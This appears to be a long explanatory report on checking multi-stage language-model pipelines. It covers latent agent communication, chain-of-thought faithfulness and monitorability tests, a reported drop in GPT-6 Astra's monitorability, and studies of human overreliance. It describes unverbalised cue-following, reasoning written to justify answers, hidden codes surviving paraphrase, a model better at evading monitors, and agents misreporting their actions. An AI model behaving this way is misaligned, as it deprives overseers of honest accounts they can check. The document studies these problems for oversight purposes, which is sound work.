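The researchers tested which later stage should see the original problem when only one can. In their pipeline, the second stage received a full restatement of the problem but passed only a condensed list to the third. Showing the original problem to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it to the third stage raised the score by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 25 points gained by showing it to every stage. Showing it to the second stage lowered the score by 2.5 points, and all seven models did worse on MATH-500 with this change than without it.

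The result makes sense because the second stage already had what it needed but passed on a condensed list. When the loss occurred at the first interface instead, both tested stages came after it and benefited about equally.

The researchers also tried to predict from the prompts which stages would lose accuracy. They expected a loss if a stage was prompted only for the expression to calculate, but not if it was allowed to reason for itself. They fixed seven predictions before running two new pipelines, one of which had two identical condensed lists feeding different kinds of stage. The rule failed, because in that pipeline the stage that was free to reason gained more than the other when the problem was restored, on all four models. For gemma-3-12B it gained 46 points, compared with 9 for the other stage. The free stage was also the one that solved the problem, so the experiment can't show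 whether its freedom or its job made the difference. Finding where a pipeline loses accuracy requires restoring the input to one stage at a time and measuring the change.

#### How far the figures carry over

These are large effects from a careful experiment, but it covered only small models (up to 24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network) and two kinds of mathematics. On the only other task with usable results, manipulating letters, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, though these involved only two models. The strict version also removes the outputs of all but the previous stage, so part of the tax may come from losing those rather than from losing the problem itself. The researchers did not test whether the strict pipeline would catch up if it could use the same number of tokens on something else, such as a second attempt.

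The falls pipeline would probably lose less than the pipelines in the experiment, because the table has the four numbers and labels that stage three needs. A strict interface is riskier for stage four, which writes for clinical staff and can't mention that the trial stopped early or excluded people with dementia unless an earlier stage passed that on.

### Getting accuracy back without losing the evidence

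Showing later stages the original problem restores accuracy, but it removes the condition that made the intermediate outputs evidence, which is that the result depended on them alone. The interface goes from y = g(m) back to y = g(m, x). With gemma-3-12B, accuracy rose by 40.5 points on 200 problems, so the pipeline got at least 81 of them right only when the later stages had the original problem. The intermediate outputs of those runs may look complete, but a reader can't tell from them what the last stage took from the original. For the same reason, someone who corrects the table and reruns the later stages can't be sure that a stage that also has the report will follow the correction.

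A designer can also take a middle option, keeping the interface strict but passing on a better message. The results on relationships suggest that this can remove much of the loss. A fuller table takes longer to read, but the reader can still see everything that reaches the next stage.

Another option is to give extra input to only one stage. If stage three receives the report as well as the table, the table no longer determines the comparison. The comparison still determines the summary, because stage four receives nothing else. The reader then knows that stage three is the step that needs an editing test or a check against the report.

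The hospital could also give stage three the short passage from stage one instead of the whole report. A person can read the passage and the table side by side, which is how they would find the swap anyway. But the experiment with half the problem suggests that a partial copy may restore very little accuracy if it leaves out something the stage needs.

### Agents that do not pass text

All of this assumes that a person can read the message m. Some researchers now build systems whose stages pass on numbers from inside the network, which a person can't read. They usually call these stages agents, meaning model calls with a role such as planner or critic.

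For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to choose the next token. It also stores other lists for each token and layer, called keys and values, in a key-value cache so that it does not have to process the earlier text again for every new token. In latent communication, one agent gives the next its hidden states or its cache instead of a written message.

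*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 works of this kind and explains their appeal by comparing how much information a token and a hidden state can hold. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 conveys at most 15 bits (2¹⁵ = 32,768). The hidden state behind that choice can hold more than 40,000 bits, including information about the alternatives the model did not choose. This comparison somewhat overstates the latent channel's advantage, because the larger figure is storage capacity, not information that the next agent uses, and because a written message has many tokens.

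#### LatentMAS and Interlat

A well-known example is LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built without any extra training. One version has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all running on the same model. It works as follows:

1. The planner receives the question and its own instruction.
2. Where a model would normally choose a token, the system takes the last layer's hidden state, adjusts it so that it resembles an ordinary input, and feeds it back in. It repeats this for a set number of steps, up to 80.
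3. The system copies the planner's cache, which covers the question, the instruction and these steps, and places it in front of the critic's own cache.
4. The critic and then the refiner go through the same process.
5. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer. No other agent writes anything.

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with agents that pass text, on nine sets of questions about mathematics, science, medicine and programming. LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate on average when the agents worked in sequence, and 4.6% more accurate when several specialists reported to a summariser. The paper's more prominent figure of 14.6% is the gain over a single model, and the text-based agents achieved most of that too. LatentMAS also used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens than the text-based agents and ran about four times as fast. A later paper, *Task-Oriented Key-Layer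 KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), keeps the same design, with three of four agents passing on caches and only the last one writing text.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, which does involve training. One agent makes a plan, and a second acts on the hidden states behind it. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 70.5% of the time with hidden states and 64.3% with the written plan, on task types from its training. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 36.9% with hidden states, 34.4% with a written plan from another agent, and 38.4% for a model trained on full written reasoning. A compressed version made communication up to 24 times faster.

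In the uncompressed version, the first agent still writes a plan that the hospital could store and read. But the second agent never receives that text. It acts on the hidden states, and the plan is at best a good guide to what they contain.

#### What the reader loses

Liu points out that written messages between agents also serve as an audit log and a debugging tool. If the falls pipeline worked like LatentMAS, its run record would contain four prompts, three large blocks of numbers and a summary. There would be no table, so nobody could find the swapped rows by comparing it with the passage, or change 12 to 30 by hand to see what happened. The hospital could store the blocks, but only a compatible model could use them.

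A LatentMAS interface would not be strict even if people could read it, because the cache includes each agent's input. Later agents therefore receive the original question along with whatever earlier agents have added.

Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that converts an agent's internal states into text. This may help developers find faults, but the next agent does not use that text, so someone would have to test how well it matches the states. Such a test is needed because, in the earlier experiment with GPT-2, numeric prompts worked well even when their nearest words formed an unrelated text.

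Liu describes a common compromise in which agents communicate with each other in numbers and use text where people need to check the work, such as in final answers. This would not have helped with the falls report, because the error was in an intermediate step and the final answer read well.

For now, the method works only with models whose internal states a developer can access, which in practice means open-weight models. A pipeline that calls a commercial model over the internet normally has to pass text.

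#### Swapping messages that nobody can read

A form of the editing test still works on a cache. The tester can't change one entry but can replace the whole message with one from a different question. Cheng, Das and Ramnath did this with LatentMAS in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), using a task that the last agent could not solve without the message. An earlier agent received four facts, each pairing a made-up name with a made-up word, and the last agent had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, an 8-billion-parameter model answered every question correctly. With a cache built from irrelevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing would produce. When the cache came from another question, about 64% of the answers matched that question's facts, so the last agent clearly used the content of the message.

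On ordinary benchmarks, where the last agent also had the question and could solve it alone, the content of the cache made almost no difference. The same model scored 93.7% on school mathematics problems both with the right cache and with one from another problem. Across seven combinations of benchmark and Qwen3 model, Cheng and colleagues ruled out an effect as large as 2.8 points, a threshold based on the gain that LatentMAS reports over text. They did not compare the cache with text, so that gain may be real, but it is not evidence that the agents passed each other useful reasoning about the problem.

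Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, independently ran a similar test and got more mixed results. On MATH-500, adding the LatentMAS message raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15 points. A message from a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the right content added the other 6.7. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the right content added only 1.9 points, too few to distinguish from chance. These figures are much less certain than those from the main benchmark tests by Cheng and colleagues, because the study used 40 to 100 problems per test, compared with their 500 problems and five repetitions. The two sets of results may also be compatible, because competition problems are harder for the last agent to solve alone, so a message can help more.

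The cache experiments are also relevant to testing a written table. On a set of medical exam questions, Cheng and colleagues found that replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by 0.4. The zeros alone would have suggested that the content mattered a great deal, but the model mainly needed a message of the usual form. Similarly, deleting the falls table could break stage three even if the stage doesn't normally rely on the numbers. Substituting a complete table from another trial is a better test of whether it does.

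## What a model's written reasoning shows about a single step

The falls table can show that stage two swapped the groups, but not why. A reader can look for the reason in the reasoning text, which the model writes before the table in the same call. Suppose that text includes the line "the report lists the controls first, so 20 belongs in the second row", but the table has 20 in the first row. The written step was right, and the table did not follow from it.

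Within a single call, the model still has the whole prompt while it writes its answer, so the reasoning text is never the only available route from prompt to answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the two routes with P for the prompt, C for the reasoning text and A for the answer. If the prompt affects the answer only through the text (P → C → A), the text accounts for the answer. If the prompt also affects the answer directly (P → A), the text can look sensible and agree with the answer without having produced it.

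The model also computes things in its activations that it never writes down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled.

Researchers measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning by making it answer immediately. They estimate its time horizon, which is the time a human would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for a wider range of tasks. Astra got almost everything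 right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer problems and assumed that it would fail them all. Without that assumption, their estimate for the short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours.

Stage three divides 0.12 by 0.20, which a person can do in under a minute. A model like Astra probably doesn't need to write out any reasoning for this step, and whatever it does write may have little to do with how it gets 0.60.

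### Five conditions

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list five conditions for learning anything useful from reasoning text. They have in mind AI developers who use a second model, called a monitor, to look for signs of harmful behaviour.

1. The reasoning text exists, and the model needs it for complex work.
2. It is in readable human language.
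3. It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer.
4. A monitor that reads it catches the harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better with the text than with the model's actions alone.

The list also applies to the hospital, although the hospital is looking for mistakes rather than harmful intent. Here the fourth condition is that a reader of stage two's reasoning notices the swap, and the fifth is that this reader does better than someone who has only the passage and the table. The fifth condition probably isn't met for this error, because comparing the passage with the table is enough to find it.

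*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows with two experiments that meeting one condition is weak evidence for meeting the others. In the first, models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three other models graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning text, the final answer and a reference answer, but for one model, DeepSeek-14B, it matched the human grade only 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one that blamed an overflow on a mechanism that can't occur. The reasoning text existed and was readable, which met the conditions in the first half of the list, but the fourth condition failed.

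In the second experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. But a simple rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence for the fifth condition.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the five to check, because nobody can read the computation and compare it with the text. Davies and Bearman describe three ways text can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write reasons to fit it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, but write words that don't reflect what it computed. Or its choice of words may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Each can be tested for, but no single test detects all three.

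| Test | What the researcher changes | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | The prompt, by adding something that favours one answer | Reasons written to fit an answer that had another cause |
| Altered reasoning | One step of the reasoning text | Text whose content makes no difference to the answer |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the reasoning text, but not its meaning | Information hidden in the exact words |

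### Planted cues

If a cue changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning text should mention the cue's influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models with questions that have no agreed answer. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue indicated whether the user was liberal or conservative. The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. The cue either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without the cue.

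They wanted to know how often an answer followed the preference while the reasoning text recorded no decision to do so. They call this the unverbalised adoption rate:

unverbalised adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − share of those answers with a recorded decision)

Suppose 50 of 100 answers follow the cue, and the reasoning text records the decision to follow it for 30 of those 50. The rate is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, so a fifth of all the answers followed the user's politics with no record of it in the reasoning.

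All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in unverbalised adoption by at most 7 points.

This matters for pipelines because much of their input comes from tools, documents and earlier stages. If the discussion section of a trial report uses enthusiastic language about the treatment, stage four might pick up that tone and write too favourable a summary, while its reasoning text mentions only the numbers. Older tests usually put the cue in the user's message, so they probably overstate how reliable reasoning text is in pipelines.

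Faithfulness percentages depend heavily on the grader. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a judge model rated 69.7% of reasoning texts as faithful, while a method that combined text matching with another model rated 82.6% as faithful. Part of the difficulty is that mentioning a hint is different from using it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the judge separates reasoning that never mentions the hint, reasoning that mentions it but argues on the merits, and reasoning that uses the hint as a reason. Counting every mention as faithful gives a higher score than counting only the last category. Gema and colleagues also found that a second judge gave higher rates of recorded decisions for every model but confirmed their main findings.

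### Altered reasoning

The editing test for the falls table also works on reasoning text. A tester would change "12 treated patients fell" to "20 treated patients fell" in stage two's reasoning, delete everything after that line, and let the model continue.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this thousands of times with small models, always starting from reasoning that had led to a correct answer. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

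| Task | Accuracy before any change | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more its answer depended on its written reasoning. The kind of mistake also differed between tasks, with changed numbers or operations in the school problems and false statements in the others. But difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of mistake. When Jia and Mu inserted false statements into the school problems, the share of wrong answers rose only to 6.5%, compared with 64.5% when they changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task. The pattern was weaker in a model specially trained in reasoning, which generally carried fewer mistakes forward.

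Google DeepMind's alignment team makes a similar argument in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. The team accepts that reasoning text is often unfaithful, but says this happens mostly on easy tasks that the model could do without the text. On hard tasks the model needs the text, so it should be informative.

Jia and Mu are less optimistic. They argue that on easy tasks the text carries no signal, and on hard tasks a mistake reaches the answer before any monitor can intervene. The second point applies to systems that act immediately. But the hospital can read the record before anyone uses the summary, so text that determines the answer would be useful to it.

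Splitting a task into small stages makes each stage easy, and a model's written reasoning is least likely to explain its output when the task is easy. Copying four numbers into a table, for example, is not hard for a current model. In a pipeline of small stages, the intermediate outputs are therefore better evidence than the reasoning behind each one.

### Paraphrase

A model could in principle encode information in the word order or choice of synonyms in its reasoning text. Researchers can test for this by having a second model paraphrase the text. If the first model is less accurate when it works from the paraphrase, the original wording helped in a way that its meaning does not explain.

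Anthropic used a more elaborate form of the test in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, training one copy of a model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then comparing their performance. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) tests the underlying assumption that paraphrasing removes any hidden code. The researchers hid information in text in six ways and tried two paraphrasing methods. The milder method failed to remove the code in five of the six cases. The more aggressive one weakened the code, but in 12% to 24% of the texts it also damaged information that mattered for the decision.

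A paraphrase test is therefore hard to interpret, because accuracy may stay the same if a hidden code survives the rewriting, and it may fall if the rewriting loses some of the ordinary meaning. Hidden codes are unlikely to be the hospital's main worry, but a summary of reasoning text is also a paraphrase, so anyone who relies on one may miss part of the original meaning.

### Why a visible error may not matter

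These tests mostly evaluate whole responses, but someone who finds a wrong line in a long reasoning text wants to know whether that line affected the answer.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps in a model's written reasoning lead to one another. They split each text into steps of about a sentence and labelled what each step does, such as stating a plan, making a calculation or doubting an earlier step. They drew an arrow from each step to the later steps that build on it. Four of the researchers annotated 31 texts by hand, with high agreement, and models from Google's Gemini family annotated another 1,260. For mathematics and science questions, a judge model also marked whether each reasoning step was correct. A reader can therefore follow the arrows from a wrong step to see whether the final answer builds on it.

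In models trained to write long reasoning, the wrong steps ended up as follows:

- 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of argument.
- 14.4% led to a wrong final answer.
- 6.0% fed into a final answer that was correct anyway.

If a reader marks 100 wrong steps, only about 14 of them will have led to a wrong answer. For example, stage two might write "treated: 20 of 100 fell" and then "wait, the controls come first, so that should be 12". The first line is an error, but it does no harm because the second corrects it. The models made an average of 19.1 such checks per text. When they explicitly corrected a step, the new version was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the old one.

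Doubt expressed in the text is also a sign that a step may be wrong. Steps that the model later endorsed were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% for steps it criticised. A reader with little time could start with the doubted steps and check whether the model resolved the doubt.

However, the arrows describe the written argument, not the model's computation. Lee and colleagues compared them with a measure of how much hiding one step changes the model's predictions for a later one. That measure predicted the arrows barely better than assuming each step depends on the steps nearest to it. A step with no arrow to the answer may still have influenced it, so 14.4% is not necessarily the share of errors that affected the model's computation. The models were also fairly old (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120B).

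An error in an intermediate output deserves attention even if the same error in the reasoning text does not. Once stage two has finished its table, for example, there is no later line to correct a wrong number in it.

### The fall in monitorability in late 2026

Most of these experiments used open-weight models, because researchers can read and edit their reasoning text. Evidence about the leading commercial models comes mainly from the companies that make them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was substantially less useful to a monitor than that of earlier models.

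OpenAI used a set of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. Astra does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint affected its answer, which theorem it used or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score depends on how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it occurred and how often it correctly reports its absence, so a monitor can't do well by always reporting the behaviour.

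When nobody tried to make Astra hide anything, a monitor that saw only the reasoning text did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of text. This was mainly because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning text was often short and sometimes empty, and it lacked evidence the monitor needed. In three of the tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long texts of similar length.

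It remained in two others, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that came with a patient's opinion. In both, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning text gave what looked like an independent justification. Planted-cue tests check for this failure. However, Astra's final answers to the health questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which made them more informative for readers who couldn't see the reasoning text.

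Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better overall than monitors that had only the actions and outputs. In separate tests that encouraged Astra to evade monitoring, it did so better than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in ordinary text.

The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's raw reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than its predecessors', with more unclear phrases. The reasoning is therefore slightly harder to read, but the larger loss is that there is less of it.

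Google DeepMind reported a milder change. Davies and Bearman quote it as saying that the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models" but that the reasoning text is "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models too, although its audits suggest that unfaithful reasoning is becoming less common. Each company uses its own tests, so readers can't use these reports to rank them. Google DeepMind does not regularly report faithfulness in its safety reports.

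### Recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. Some safety researchers blamed this design for making the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

A language model normally passes each token through a stack of layers once and then chooses the next token. With recurrent depth, it passes the token through some or all of the same layers again before choosing. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that uses its 22 layers twice for every token. It therefore does 44 layers' worth of computation but stores only 22. The model writes nothing between the two passes, though it can still write reasoning text.

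Some experts worry that the more work a model does between one written word and the next, the fewer of its steps it has to write down. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network calling Astra's design "potentially reckless". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might take the method further until no readable steps remained.

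OpenAI has not fully confirmed the design, and its researchers told critics that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of computation in Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture.

Raschka thinks general capability is the more likely cause. A better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and that nobody seems to consider Sol much harder to interpret for that reason.

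Both explanations predict shorter reasoning text, so length alone can't distinguish between them. They also overlap, because extra passes are one way to make a model more capable. The system card's statement that architecture was not responsible doesn't settle the question either, because it is about Astra's ability to control its reasoning text, not how much the text reveals.

Pachocki's figure favours the capability explanation. Astra's time horizon without reasoning text was more than eight times Sol's, which would be a large gain from at most a doubling of depth since GPT-4. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure, and the time horizon may not grow in proportion to depth. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in the loops.

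### What providers let users see

Raschka notes that OpenAI has hidden most raw reasoning from users since o1, its first reasoning model. Users can get a summary instead, but not always. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google also moved to summaries in 2025, with Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's, can store the full raw text.

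Companies have reasons for withholding it. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could train their own models on the text, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. (Some outside evaluators get the raw text under special agreements.)

A summary is further from the computation than the raw reasoning text. According to Li and colleagues, it may remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this on commercial summaries. If they are right, the reader loses the expressions of doubt that *ReasoningFlow* found useful for identifying wrong steps. A run record should at least indicate whether it contains raw reasoning or a summary.

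The hospital can rely less on either by asking for the evidence in the output itself. If stage two must quote the sentence it used beside each number in the table, the quotation becomes part of the intermediate output, and no provider will remove it. The quotation may not reveal why the model chose that number, but a person can check whether the sentence is in the report and whether it refers to the treated patients or the controls.

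## Whether people find errors by reading the steps

A quotation beside each number helps only if somebody reads it closely enough to notice that 20 is the figure for the controls. Researchers can fairly easily show that people like seeing the steps, but few early studies tested whether people catch more mistakes that way.

### What the AI Chains study measured

The best-known positive result comes from the user study in *AI Chains*. Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people without machine-learning expertise at a large software company. Each did one task twice with the same model, once through a chain of steps whose outputs they could read and edit, and once through a single text box. Some turned blunt notes on a colleague's presentation into a friendly review, and others made English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris.

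Two raters who did not know which interface produced each result preferred the chain's result 85% and 80% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their control over the system at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. They also agreed more strongly that the chain was "transparent about how it arrives at its final result". Participants using the text box often reran the model without changing anything, hoping for a better answer. They did this less with the chain and spent more of their effort refining what the model had written.

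People made better reviews and flashcards with the chain, and they felt better informed. But Wu and colleagues did not plant mistakes in the steps or count how many mistakes people found. Someone could truthfully give the falls pipeline the highest rating for transparency and still approve the swapped table.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured whether people found errors. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that browses the web and runs code for a user. The interface shows a trace of the agent's steps, which lists each action with summaries and screenshots. The team ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

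The researchers began by watching people use the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. In another task, according to the trace, the agent had added three items to a food order. The participant read this and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

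Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text justified the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

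| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers come from 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the ranking is less clear than it looks. The flowchart may have had the errors that were hardest to find, because each display had its own tasks, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer. People also spent longest on the specification and went back to the full trace more often when using it, so the extra reading may have helped as much as the list did.

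The last comparison was fairer. The researchers linked the specification to the full trace and had 12 new participants use both this interface and the ordinary one, with the tasks balanced between them. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary one. They took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary one. But they were also more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

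Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and accuracy rose with the new one only because they accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the old one.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Still, people missed as many errors as before, even though the new design gave them much of what earlier participants had asked for.

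### Why a sensible process is reassuring

Researchers call accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong overreliance. Participants who did this with the three displays often cited the agent's process as their reason. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". Others said that the agent had visited the right sites or done what they would have done.

A sensible plan is some evidence of competence, but little evidence that each step went right. The falls pipeline has the same good plan in both runs, including the one with the swapped table, so their flowcharts would look identical.

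A summary can hide the faulty step for a similar reason. It tends to name the action and leave out the content. "Extracted the number of patients and falls in each group" is a fair description of stage two whether or not the model swapped the rows.

The summary may also repeat the agent's mistake. In the study of the final interface, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put a green check mark beside every requirement listed as complete in the trace, even if it wasn't. They suspect these marks contributed to the misplaced confidence. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was carrying out a different action from the one the agent described. In three trials, people noticed an unexpected result but overlooked the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

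People also tend to check whatever is easiest to check. Several participants confirmed the agent's arithmetic and missed an error elsewhere. In the falls pipeline, someone who divides 0.20 by 0.12 will get 1.67, as the model did, and may feel they have verified the result.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 online workers. Each worker read one moral judgement about a pictured situation, along with a model's reasoning, and answered whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers left the reasoning intact in some cases and damaged it in one of three ways in the others.

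| Reasoning text | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| A necessary step removed | 39.4% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% |

Readers who missed the damage trusted the system about as much as people who had read intact reasoning. Fewer readers reported an error when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "it is evident that" (40.5%, compared with 47.0% for the original wording), but their trust in the system did not change. Some of the removed steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating, and moral judgements have no source document to check against. However, the question prompted people to look for errors, which everyday use does not.

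Other evidence complicates the idea that written steps make people gullible. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Each participant saw the AI's answers with one kind of explanation, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
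|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A later explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Later arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues call reasoning text persuasive but not informative. Their figures are slightly more favourable, since the text raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. But each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so neither interpretation is secure. The clearest warning comes from the one-sided explanation, which a model wrote after the AI had answered. People most often rated it as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but those who received it accepted the most wrong answers. Arguments on both sides were the only addition that raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

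Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to give less weight to their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), researchers gave participants a relevant fact and told them the AI did not have it. Participants still agreed with the AI 81.7% of the time when they saw extensive reasoning and 77.3% of the time when they saw none. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect.

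In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and logged how 77 people worked with those answers. People who accepted more errors tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole sections of the answers. Some hesitated over an error, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted it. These are correlations, so stopping people from pasting would not necessarily make them more careful.

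### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A reader can catch more errors by rejecting more work, including sound work. Signal detection theory separates this from a real improvement by using two measures. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reader rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reader rejects.

Suppose a reviewer at the hospital checks ten trial summaries, five of them faulty, and gives each a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The faulty summaries get 9, 8, 7, 5 and 4, and the sound ones get 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The reviewer sends back every summary whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

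| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 10 |

The scores are the same in both rows, so the reviewer is no better at telling faulty summaries from sound ones. Only the threshold, or decision criterion, has changed. Accuracy does not reflect this change because it is 80% in both cases.

Researchers usually estimate the two qualities as follows:

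d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means that the reader distinguishes faulty from sound work better. A negative c means that the reader leans towards rejecting. Applied to the figures from Park and colleagues, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions but only 0.75 for missing steps. (These are rough values, because they pool hundreds of people who each judged one text.)

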